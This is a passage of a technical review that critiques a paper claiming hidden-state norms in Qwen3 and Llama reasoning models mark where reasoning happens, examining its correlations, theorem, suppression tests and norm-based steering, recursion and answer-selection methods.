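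In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the activity of the top five features per layer and the average norm of thinking answers both rise in roughly the last quarter of the layers. In the two Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, both measures often rise only in the last few layers.

The difference between the families makes it harder to claim that the rise shows where reasoning happens. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model solves 63.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, and Qwen3-8B solves 63.7 per cent. If the claim were right, the Llama model would have to do in a few of its 80 layers what Qwen3-8B does in about nine of its 36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama's pretraining data contained less structured reasoning, so its reasoning features formed in later layers. But if the rise is part of preparing the output, one would expect it near the end of any model,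 however the model reasons.

The plotted feature activity is the features' activation in thinking answers divided by their activation in non-thinking answers at the same layer. This ratio is sensible because it largely cancels out general growth in the size of hidden states. However, the features were selected for being more active in thinking answers, so the denominator can be tiny. An activation of 2 gives a ratio of 4 if the non-thinking average is 0.5, and 40 if it is 0.05.

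Zhang and colleagues also report that the late rise in the norm persists when they change the sparse autoencoder's size, training time or sparsity. The rise had to persist, because training a sparse autoencoder on recorded hidden states doesn't change their norms.

### Two curves that rise with depth

Zhang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the norm follows the features. On their scale, the correlation is 100 if two quantities always rise together, −100 if one always falls when the other rises, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the range over three Qwen3 models and one Llama model. The first column of results uses all layers, and the second uses only the last quarter.

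| Measure | Correlation with reasoning features | Correlation with output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the hidden state | 84 to 88 | 52 to 67 |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction read from the layer | −72 to −62 | −35 to −23 |
| Entropy of the hidden state's own entries | −70 to −20 | −32 to −9 |
| Entropy of the attention weights | −54 to 2 | 23 to 37 |

The correlations of 84 to 88 are weaker evidence than they look, because they are calculated across layers and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate strongly. In a model whose norm grows by 4.5 per cent at every layer, the norm has a correlation of 100 with both the layer number and the electricity used on the token so far.

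A detrended test would remove the part of the correlation that depth alone can explain. One version is the partial correlation,

(r_nf − r_nd × r_fd) / √((1 − r_nd²)(1 − r_fd²))

where r_nf is the correlation between norm and features, r_nd the one between norm and depth, and r_fd the one between features and depth, all on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose r_nf is 0.86. If the norm has a correlation of 0.95 with depth and the features have one of 0.90, only 0.04 is left. If both correlations with depth are 0.80, 0.61 is left. Zhang and colleagues don't report either correlation with depth, so their result is compatible with a strong link between norm and features or with almost none. Another version would compare changes from one layer to the next, and ask whether the norm rises most at the layers where the features do.

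Comparing tokens within a single layer would avoid the problem of depth, but it would need a control, because a hidden state with a larger norm tends to produce larger activations for many features, whatever they represent. If features for cooking or geography correlated with the norm as strongly as the reasoning features do, the correlation would not be specific to reasoning.

The other measures in the table are also weak baselines. Zhang and colleagues apply softmax to a hidden state's entries and compute the entropy of the result. Softmax gives a more concentrated result for a vector with a larger norm. For the entries (1, 0) it gives 73 and 27 per cent, and for (3, 0) it gives 95 and 5, so this entropy tends to fall when the norm rises. The entropy of the next-token prediction has the same tendency because its formula leaves out the model's final normalisation. A correlation of −72 is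 nearly as informative as one of 84, although Zhang and colleagues present the negative correlations in their conference slides as a failure of the entropy measures. The −72 may also partly reflect the norm with its sign reversed.

### A theorem about two average states

The theorem in *The Tell-Tale Norm* relates the total activation of the reasoning features to a difference in norms. Let t be the average hidden state over all tokens of a thinking answer, and n the average over a non-thinking answer, both at the same layer. The theorem assumes that:

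- the sparse autoencoder's directions have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, and it rebuilds hidden states accurately;
- n is a base component b plus a little noise, and t is b plus a reasoning component r;
- b and r are nearly perpendicular;
- one set of features represents b and is about equally active in both answers, while a nearly separate set represents r.

The proof starts from the same expansion that connects a layer's update to the norm:

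|t|² = |b|² + |r|² + 2b·r

The last term is small because b and r are nearly perpendicular, and |n|² is close to |b|². Subtracting gives |t|² − |n|² ≈ |r|². Next, r is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions of length 1, so |r|² is close to the sum of the squared activations of the reasoning features. Finally, for k numbers that are not negative, the sum is at least the square root of the sum of their squares and at most √k times that root. With activations of 3 and 4, the root is 5, the sum is 7 and the upper limit is 7.07. Putting these together, the total increase in reasoning-feature activation lies between two multiples of

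√(|t|² − |n|²)

after an allowance for errors.

Zhang and colleagues checked the assumptions on two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly in the last quarter of the layers. The base had length 186.1, the reasoning component r had length 116.9, and the cosine between them was 0.057, so t is about 225 long. If n has the same length as the base, the square root in the theorem is 127, which is 9 per cent above the true length of r. At layer 5 the cosine was 0.31. If the lengths had the same ratio there, the estimate would be 41 per cent too high. The approximation is therefore reasonable in late layers but poor in early ones.

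The bounds are loose. The checks used 668 reasoning features, and √668 is about 26, so a reasoning component of length 116.9 is consistent with a total activation from 117 to about 3,020. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the bound tight in their slides.

The constant in the theorem's lower bound also differs from the one in its proof. It is close to 1 in the theorem's statement, but in the last step of the proof it is 1 divided by the square root of the number of reasoning features, or about 0.04 for 668 features. The statement is right on this point, because a sum of non-negative numbers can't be smaller than the square root of the sum of their squares.

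The upper bound is wrong as stated. It defines k as the number of reasoning features active at one token, but the theorem concerns averages over tokens, and different tokens can activate different features. Suppose an answer has two tokens, one activating only feature A and the other only feature B, each with activation 1. Each feature's average activation is 0.5, so the total is 1. The average reasoning component has length 0.71, so with k = 1 the stated bound on the total is only 0.71. The last step of the proof instead uses the number of all reasoning features, which gives a bound of 1.

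The allowance for errors is a bigger problem. The paper reports an average reconstruction error of 8.7 per cent (below 5 in the slides). If that is a fraction of the hidden state's length, the formula gives an allowance of about 16,800, while |t|² − |n|² is only about 16,100. The lower bound then requires the square root of a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Real errors probably cancel out to some extent, so norms and features may still be related in roughly the way the theorem describes, but Zhang and colleagues would have observed that relationship without proving it.

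### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not require r to be related to reasoning. The component r is whatever separates the average thinking answer from the average non-thinking one. It could reflect the fact that thinking answers are longer and contain more first-person planning, more repetition and more words like "wait". The same proof applied to formal and casual answers would show that the norm signals formality. The result also follows mostly from the assumption that r is nearly perpendicular to b, because adding a perpendicular vector always makes a vector longer.

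The theorem compares two answers at one layer, so it doesn't justify comparing layers with each other. Suppose the average hidden states at layer 10 have lengths 34 for the thinking answer and 30 for the other, which gives √(34² − 30²) = 16. If every hidden state is five times as long at layer 30, the same calculation gives 80. The theorem would then allow five times as much reasoning-feature activation at layer 30, although the two answers differ by the same proportion at both layers. A late rise in the norm could be ordinary growth with depth or a sign of more reasoning, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

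The theorem also uses the norm of the average state, while the plots show the average of the tokens' norms. These two measures can rank two answers in opposite orders. Suppose the thinking answer has the states (3, 4) and (3, −4), and the non-thinking answer has (4, 1) and (4, −1). The average norm is 5 for thinking and about 4.1 for non-thinking. But the average states are (3, 0) and (4, 0), so the norm in the theorem is smaller for thinking. The average squared norm equals the squared norm of the average state plus the spread around it (25 = 9 + 16 for the thinking answer), so an answer with more varied hidden states can have a higher average norm for that reason alone.

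Zhang and colleagues find higher average norms in thinking answers, both across tokens at layer 34 of Qwen3-8B and across layers in Qwen3-4B. Because this comparison holds the layer fixed, growth with depth can't explain the difference. It is probably their best observational evidence, but it doesn't separate reasoning from style. The gap also widens in later layers, but a constant 10 per cent gap would also grow in absolute terms, from 5 when the norm is 50 to 30 when it is 300.

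### Reasoning features or reasoning vocabulary

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features chosen by this kind of contrast respond to reasoning or to the words that go with it. They used six models from the Gemma and Llama families, including the smaller of the two Llama models that Zhang and colleagues studied. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated written reasoning from ordinary web text.

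They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed a large effect.

For features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detects and write counterexamples. These were either texts without reasoning that should activate the feature or reasoning paraphrased so that it should not. They examined 248 features this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

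Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes every active feature. The word "wait" can be represented by one direction, which adds little penalty, while reasoning that varies from problem to problem may be spread over many directions, each too weak to justify its penalty. The autoencoder can then capture the word and miss most of the reasoning.

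The test doesn't apply exactly to *The Tell-Tale Norm*. Zhang and colleagues compared two answers to the same question, which controls for topic better than a comparison with web text but doesn't control for phrasing. Ma and colleagues also set a strict standard, because a feature had to stay inactive on reasoning vocabulary alone and stay active through every paraphrase. They say that reasoning might be spread over many features or mixed with word-like patterns in one. Their result makes activity in a handful of contrast-selected features a doubtful standard for checking the norm, but it doesn't show that the models lack internal representations of reasoning.

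### Connectives and uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which tokens have high norms in Qwen3-8B. At layer 20, these include many general words such as "can", "might" and "still". At layer 30, connectives such as "if", "then", "so" and "but" dominate. The tokens that most activate the reasoning features shift similarly, from words like "polynomial" and "vector" at layer 20 to "but", "thus" and "if" at layer 30. The high-norm tokens and the feature-activating tokens overlap only partly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the norm being a single number, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the chosen features.

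Word clouds are a poor way to compare norms, because the size of a word depends on its total norm over all its high-norm occurrences. A connective with a norm of 210 at 200 places gets a total of 42,000, while a rarer word with a norm of 400 at ten places gets only 4,000. An average per occurrence would be fairer. It would also help to measure the same words in text without reasoning. If the word "if" has an equally high norm in a recipe ("if the dough is sticky, add flour"), the high norm is due to the word itself rather than to reasoning.

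Growth in norms with depth is less likely to explain the correlation with output entropy. Each generated token has only one output entropy, so the correlation must come from differences between tokens. Zhang and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign of a critical step at which several continuations are plausible. But a model can be uncertain without reasoning, as it might be after "my favourite colour is".

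The entropy evidence and the word evidence may also be the same finding. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite for the link between entropy and reasoning, reports that high-entropy tokens in written reasoning are often connectives such as "however", "thus" and "since". If norms are high where the next word is uncertain, connectives could have high norms for that reason alone.

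The link between norm and entropy may be partly mechanical, because entropy neurons lower a model's confidence by increasing the norm of its activations. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), raising the activation of one such neuron generally raised output entropy, though entropy sometimes fell. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found a pair of sparse-autoencoder features in directions that the output matrix maps nearly to zero, and their combined activation closely follows output entropy. Those directions account for a substantial part of the norm. Neither paper studied Qwen3, so it is unknown how much of the correlation of 52 to 67 comes from this mechanism.

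Zhang and colleagues prefer to explain larger norms by training. They argue that tokens that are hard to predict receive larger corrections, which lengthen the hidden states over time. Part of the argument comes from image classifiers, in which a longer vector separates the scores of the candidate answers more sharply. High norms should then accompany confident predictions, but in their own data they accompany uncertain ones. The final normalisation also removes the direct effect of length on the scores. The argument could still be right about hard tokens, which may stay uncertain however much training they receive, but the norm would then reflect difficulty more than reasoning.

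In Qwen3-8B, the norm rises between layers 27 and 34 on every test, including those that mostly need general knowledge. Norms summed over a whole answer are highest on AIME and GPQA, the hardest tests, but the sum grows with the length of the answer. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's is also highest on these two tests, which is better evidence of a link with difficulty because length affects the ratio less. Norm peaks are least frequent but largest on the two school maths tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm is "not a complete or one-dimensional characterization of reasoning".

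### Which written steps matter

A stronger test would use a measure of reasoning that depends on neither the norm nor a sparse autoencoder. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) provide one for steps in written text, each roughly a sentence, in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They cut sentences out of correct maths solutions by five reasoning models and checked whether the model could still reach the right answer. A step counts as important if it belongs to a small set that lets the model answer correctly in at least four of five attempts, and from which no step can be removed. The remaining text must also be reasonably likely under the model, so a lone sentence stating the answer doesn't qualify.

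On average, these sets contained 18 to 31 per cent of the steps up to the point where the model had enough to answer. Nikankin and colleagues then trained a probe on the hidden states of each step, averaged over its tokens and combined across all layers. The probe separated important steps from clearly removable ones with 80 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because hidden states depend only on the text so far, they held this information before the model wrote the later steps that relied on it.

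The probe learned more than to recognise kinds of sentence. When the model processed each step without the preceding text, accuracy fell to between 57 and 76 per cent. Position, length and certain phrases predicted importance better than chance but much worse than the hidden states did. Connectives did not reliably show which steps mattered. In a random sample of steps, "So include." and "So remainder 3." both appeared, but only the first was removable. Some of the probe's accuracy does come from simpler sources, since a probe on a model with random weights also beat chance.

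Probes trained on single layers identified important steps with similar accuracy, whether the layer was early or late, though none matched the probe that used all layers. A probe on the second-last layer alone scored between 76.6 and 82.5 per cent. If the late surge in the norm marked where the model reasons, late layers might be expected to identify important steps much better than early ones. The accuracy of early layers means that much of the information is available well before the surge. The accuracy of late layers is weaker evidence of where reasoning happens, because late hidden states keep much of what earlier layers added.

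Like any probes, these may pick up information that the model never uses. Nikankin and colleagues also left out steps of intermediate importance, which makes the task easier, and reported each probe's best score during training, which slightly inflates the results. They obtained their labels using the model's gradients, but labels obtained by trying to remove steps in random order gave similar accuracy.

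Nikankin and colleagues did not examine norms separately, and their probes could use both the norm and the direction of a hidden state. Their experiment would test the reasoning claim directly if the probe had to predict which steps are important from the norms alone, with one number per layer for each step. Accuracy close to 80 per cent would be strong evidence that norms track reasoning in written text. If accuracy were no better than that of a probe given only the length and position of each sentence, the norms would add no information beyond what is visible in the text.

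## What happens when high-norm states are weakened or reprocessed

Correlations cannot show whether a model depends on its high-norm states, so Zhang and colleagues weakened those states in five Qwen3 models and two Llama models and measured the loss of accuracy. They also tried to improve answers by giving high-norm states extra processing, steering towards them, and preferring answers that contain more of them.

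### Scaling hidden states to a tenth

The suppression test multiplies a token's hidden state by 0.1 at each layer in the last quarter of the model where the token's norm exceeds a threshold. The control does the same to randomly chosen tokens at the same rate, which ranges from 0.5 to 10 per cent of tokens per layer. In Qwen3-8B, the last quarter has nine layers, so random suppression at 1 per cent per layer affects about 9 per cent of tokens at least once. At 10 per cent per layer, it affects 61 per cent.

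The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-14B at a rate of 1 per cent. BBH is a collection of varied hard tasks, and GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K.

| Test | Intact | High-norm states scaled | Random states scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.79 | 11.38 | 46.83 |
| BBH | 85.33 | 52.76 | 75.40 |
| AIME | 66.25 | 30.13 | 43.33 |
| GSM-Plus | 83.71 | 70.26 | 79.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.56 | 50.87 | 60.20 |
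| GSM8K | 96.13 | 86.05 | 90.32 |

The smaller Llama model shows the same pattern more weakly. At 1 per cent, its GPQA score falls from 50.45 to 47.55 with high-norm suppression and to 48.64 with random suppression. At 10 per cent, its GSM8K score falls from 88.34 to 72.83 with high-norm suppression and to 82.71 with random suppression.

At 1 per cent, random suppression cut Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 61.83 to 33.33, and high-norm suppression cut it to 25.00. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues call this "Causal proof!" and describe the model under random suppression as "fine", which understates how far its score fell.

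Some of the published numbers also appear to be wrong. For Qwen3-32B, the random-suppression scores seem to be in the wrong columns. At a suppression rate of 0.5 per cent, GSM8K appears to fall from 96.44 to 85.39 while GPQA rises from 64.40 to 83.87. If the scores are instead in alphabetical order by test, they are all close to their baselines. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B have identical MMLU-Pro scores under high-norm suppression at three of the four rates, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Qwen3-4B has a baseline AIME score of 72.83 in this experiment, but its scores for the two years of the test average 58.33 elsewhere in the paper.

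Most of the AIME scores under suppression are whole multiples of 1/60, as a single run on the 60 problems would give, although the paper describes its results as averages of eight runs. A single run scoring around 50 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so small differences on AIME mean little.

The main result stands despite these problems. With the Qwen3-32B columns corrected, high-norm suppression does more harm than random suppression in almost every comparison. It is harder to establish what causes the difference.

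### What the scaling changes

Multiplying a hidden state by 0.1 shortens it without changing its direction. The Qwen3 and Llama models apply RMSNorm before each sublayer, so the next sublayer receives the same input as before and computes the same update for that token. That update is added to a much shorter state, so it changes the state's direction much more. For example, an update of length 50 is 5 per cent as long as a state of length 1,000, but 50 per cent as long as a state of length 100.

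If the program also multiplied every later update to the token by 0.1, the final normalisation would undo the scaling and no prediction would change. Scaling a state after the last layer has no effect for the same reason. The damage therefore comes from giving later updates ten times their usual weight relative to what is already in the residual stream, not from the loss of length itself.

This result fits poorly with the claim that late layers do the reasoning. Scaling down a state at the start of the last quarter of the model weakens everything the earlier layers wrote and gives more weight to what the late layers add. If the late layers did the essential work, that work would now have more influence on the prediction. The damage suggests that the model needs the earlier content. However, Zhang and colleagues suppressed states throughout the last quarter at once, which also weakened some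 late updates. Testing one layer at a time would be more informative.

The random control doesn't match the size of the disturbance. Scaling a state of length 1,000 to a tenth of its length removes a vector of length 900, while doing the same to an ordinary state of length 200 removes one of length 180, so the high-norm condition is five times as severe by this measure. But scaling may change the ordinary state's direction more once the next update is added. If that update has length 50 and is at right angles to the state, scaling changes the resulting direction by 24 degrees for the long state and by 54 degrees for the ordinary one. On that assumption, the mismatch biases the comparison against the hypothesis, which makes the greater damage from high-norm suppression stronger evidence for it.

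Real high-norm tokens might also receive larger updates, which would change the comparison again. One could settle this by measuring the angle by which each intervention rotates a token's final hidden state, then comparing high-norm and ordinary tokens with equal angles.

The damage may also come from suppressing massive activations, which the paper never mentions. The suppression algorithm computes norms for all tokens, with no exception for the first. Massive activations usually last until the final few layers, so if the algorithm is applied to the prompt, the first token will probably still have by far the highest norm when suppression begins.

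Scaling the first token once might do little, because a norm of 10,000 would fall to 1,000 and ordinary updates would still hardly change the state's direction. But with a threshold of 300, the program would scale the token again at the next layer, to about 100, and later updates could then change its direction considerably. Many attention heads use this token as a sink, so the damage could spread to the whole response. Random suppression at 1 per cent would reach the first token in only about one response in eleven. Repeating the experiment without the first token and other massive tokens would show how much of the gap they explain.

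### Broken reasoning or broken text

Even with a perfect control, the experiment would show only that high-norm states matter for writing correct answers. If they matter for reasoning in particular, suppressing them should do much less harm to the model's predictions on text that requires no reasoning. All six tests give the model a problem to work through, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how suppression affects prediction of other text, such as ordinary news articles.

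The gap between the two kinds of suppression doesn't closely follow the amount of reasoning each of the six tests requires. In Qwen3-14B at 1 per cent, the gap is about 4 points on GSM8K, which consists of multi-step arithmetic, and 9 points on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. It is 35 points on GPQA, but GPQA needs both specialist knowledge and long reasoning.

Answer length could explain part of this pattern. If 1 per cent of tokens are scaled at each of nine layers, a 300-token answer involves 27 scalings and a 10,000-token answer involves 900. Harder problems lead to longer answers, so suppression has more chances to disrupt them, whatever the norm signifies.

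The GPQA score of 11.38 is also well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a model that had lost only its ability to reason should still be able to guess. Many responses probably contained no usable answer, as with Mistral's low scores in the void experiment, even though Zhang and colleagues used a more lenient program to extract answers this time. Random suppression also pushes the GPQA score below the guessing level at higher rates, reducing it to 5.58 at a rate of 5 per cent.

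The paper's worked example is consistent with this. In it, Alice gets a third of some money, Bob gets a quarter of the remainder, and Carol gets the last $60. When 271 of the 2,048 tokens are suppressed at random, the model's text contains broken words and stray Chinese phrases, but it still reaches the correct total of $120. When 91 high-norm tokens are suppressed, the model never completes the calculation, and its text turns into rows of dollar signs.

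Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-norm tokens are pivots in the chain of reasoning. But the second response fails to copy a name from the question, listing the friends as "Alice, Bob, and Cinderella" before any reasoning is necessary. Both responses show damage to language in general, and the second is worse. The comparison also includes only one pair of responses.

Uncertainty could also make high-norm tokens more fragile. Norms tend to be higher where the model is less certain of the next token, and a disturbance there can more easily change which word the model picks. A control that suppressed ordinary-norm states at equally uncertain tokens would test this. No independent group seems to have repeated the suppression experiment.

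### Running a layer again at norm peaks

If a norm peak marks a difficult moment, extra computation there might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Adaptive Layer-wise Reasoning Recursion. When a token's norm is a peak by Tukey's rule, the method feeds the layer's output back into the same layer. It stops when the state or its norm changes very little, or after a fixed number of passes. In the detailed algorithm, it also stops if the norm falls below the threshold or grows too large.

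On AIME 2024, the method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, or three more of the 30 problems. The other six models gained between 3 and 8 points. Gains on MMLU-Pro ranged from about 1 to 4 points, and GSM8K scores hardly changed in most models. The paper reports average gains of 4.51 per cent overall and 9.13 per cent on hard tests. These averages cover all three of its methods and are relative, so a rise from 60 to 70 counts as 16.7 per cent.

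Reprocessing a state more times can lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B scored 66.67 on AIME 2024 with one extra pass and 36.67 with eight. A fixed threshold, set at the average norm on MMLU-Pro, reduced the score to 23.33. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeated passes through layer 25 made the norm grow rapidly, and after four passes it was likely to exceed the model's usual range. These passes therefore don't appear to refine the state toward a stable value.

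The experiment lacks a comparison with extra passes at randomly chosen tokens. If those helped as much, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from using the norm to choose when to apply it. The poor result with a fixed threshold doesn't settle this, because that version probably reprocessed far more tokens as well as different ones.

Other researchers have obtained gains from rerunning layers without using norms at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, reran blocks of layers in frozen models for every token. Simply repeating a block usually made the model worse. They therefore divided the usual change into K smaller steps:

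new state = old state + (block's output − old state) / K

Suppose a block adds the same vector of length 10 on every pass. Two ordinary passes add a vector of length 20, but two half-steps add one of length 10, so the later layers receive a state much like those in training. If the block's output changes after the first half-step, the second half-step can correct the direction.

A version of this method raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 2.64 points. The peak-based gain for Qwen3-4B was 3.74 points, so using the norm might add some benefit, but the two studies used different models and settings. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest but consistent gains from stabilised repetition.

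The best layers to repeat were near the middle, at 45 to 60 per cent of the depth. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention heads in late layers are too specialised for repetition. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, recommend concentrating extra computation in the deeper layers, and their method uses full passes without damping. The results may be compatible, because one method repeats layers for every token and the other only for rare peaks. This explanation fits the poor accuracy of peak-based recursion at τ = 0.5, where peaks are much more common.

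Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, found no significant benefit from adding a loop to Qwen3-8B without training. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 per cent on GSM8K (p = 0.06) and from 76.0 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 (p = 0.74). The loop increased the computation per token by about 25 per cent. They argue that a loop should beat both the original model and the best other use of the same computation, such as a longer answer.

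In their work with a much smaller model, a trained loop raised accuracy from 44 to 48 per cent, partly because more answers finished within the token limit. Telling the original model to stop reasoning shortly before the limit raised its accuracy to 54 per cent without using more compute per token. The loop still helped when both models used this rule, but comparing it only with the original model without the rule would have been misleading about its benefit.

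Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 16,384 tokens, which a long attempt at an AIME problem can exceed. They don't report how many responses reached the limit with and without recursion. Some of the ten-point gain could therefore come from more responses finishing within the limit.

### Steering towards earlier high-norm states

The second method, Endogenous Reasoning State Steering, stores high-norm states from earlier in the same response. When it intervenes, it finds the stored state closest in direction to the current state and adds a scaled copy of it to the current state.

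The paper gives two opposite rules for when to steer. In the main text, the program steers when the current norm is a peak. In the detailed algorithm and an appendix on combining the methods, it steers after a run of unusually low norms. The first rule reinforces states whose norms are already high, while the second is meant to counteract a period of low norms. The same gain would therefore support a different idea about norms under each rule.

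Zhang and colleagues choose the most similar stored state because adding it increases the norm the most. But in a pre-norm model, this choice also changes the next layer's input the least. Suppose the current state has length 100 and the program adds a vector of length 50:

| Cosine between the two vectors | New norm | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0° |
| 0.9 | 147 | 8.5° |
| 0.5 | 132 | 19° |

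Any benefit must therefore come from the remaining change in the state's direction or from the increase in its norm, which makes it harder for later updates to change its direction.

The paper compares norm steering with methods that use output entropy, token probabilities or sparse-autoencoder features. The averages below cover seven tests, with each of the two AIME years counted as one test.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
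|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.6 | 58.5 |
| Norm | 73.4 | 62.2 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 72.7 | 61.9 |
| Entropy | 69.8 | 59.3 |
| Token probability | 69.8 | 59.3 |

Norm steering clearly beats the two methods based on the model's output. It does about as well as feature steering and doesn't require training an autoencoder. On AIME 2024, norm steering scored 66.67 and feature steering 65.00 in Qwen3-4B, while in Llama-8B they scored 51.67 and 53.33. These results are the best practical argument for the norm, but they don't show that either method strengthens reasoning specifically. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) mentions earlier work in which amplifying a few influential activations was enough to encourage written reasoning. Steering might similarly change how a model writes its answers, for example by making it check them more often.

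### Choosing the answer with the highest norm

The third method generates several answers to a question and uses norms to pick one. With Qwen3-4B, this gave 66.67 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with an average of 60.00 per cent across eight answers. With Qwen3-1.7B, it made no difference on that test.

The paper defines the score in three ways. In the main text, it is the sum of the norms over all tokens and the last two-thirds of the layers. In an appendix, it is based on the heights of norm peaks in the final third of the response and the deepest quarter of the layers. In the sensitivity analysis, the default is the number of peaks divided by the number of tokens.

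Summing the norms favours long answers. At a single layer, 5,000 tokens with an average norm of 200 add up to 1 million, while 8,000 tokens with an average norm of 180 add up to 1.44 million, so the longer answer scores higher despite its lower average norm. Choosing the longest answer would therefore be an informative baseline, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

Length probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a score divided by the number of tokens performed about as well as the sum. Using only middle layers gave worse results, with 61.67 per cent on AIME 2024 and 53.33 per cent on AIME 2025. This suggests that late-layer norms contain some information about which answers are correct, but it doesn't show that the model computed those answers in the late layers.

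Norm selection also competes with voting methods that weight or filter answers by the model's confidence. On Qwen3-4B, weighted voting scored higher than norm selection on BBH (89.81 against 87.20) but much lower on MMLU-Pro (61.12 against 71.41). Its MMLU-Pro score is almost seven points below the average for a single answer, which is surprisingly poor for a vote and raises doubts about how well the baseline was set up. The comparison omits ordinary majority voting, which picks the most common answer.

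*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, 2026) compares majority voting with a method that selects answers using changes in the hidden states over the course of a response. The method cut token use by up to 70 per cent while maintaining or improving average accuracy. So hidden states can help to pick good answers, but this result doesn't show that their norms alone are enough.

### When higher norms stop helping

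Combining steering with selection helps test whether higher norms improve reasoning. If they do, steering should produce better answers and selection should still find the best of them. In Qwen3-4B, each method alone raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 56.67 per cent to at least 60 per cent, but together they lowered it to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that steering alters the norms on which selection relies. A norm that rises when steering adds a vector is apparently a poorer guide to answer quality than one that rises without intervention, as one would expect if high norms result from useful processing rather than cause it.

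The methods also lower scores on some tasks. On NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 28.80 to 25.18 with recursion and to 25.24 with steering. Both methods also reduced accuracy on PubMedQA's medical questions, while instruction-following scores rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to overthinking, in which a model tries to derive a fact it should recall.

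If the losses on NQ-Open occurred because the model reasoned too hard, they would support a link between norms and reasoning, but they could also come from disturbing states that already contained the right fact. The gains on MMLU-Pro blur the division between reasoning and recall, since that test requires a lot of knowledge. Applying the same interventions to random tokens on NQ-Open would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as much, the loss would be a side effect of the intervention.
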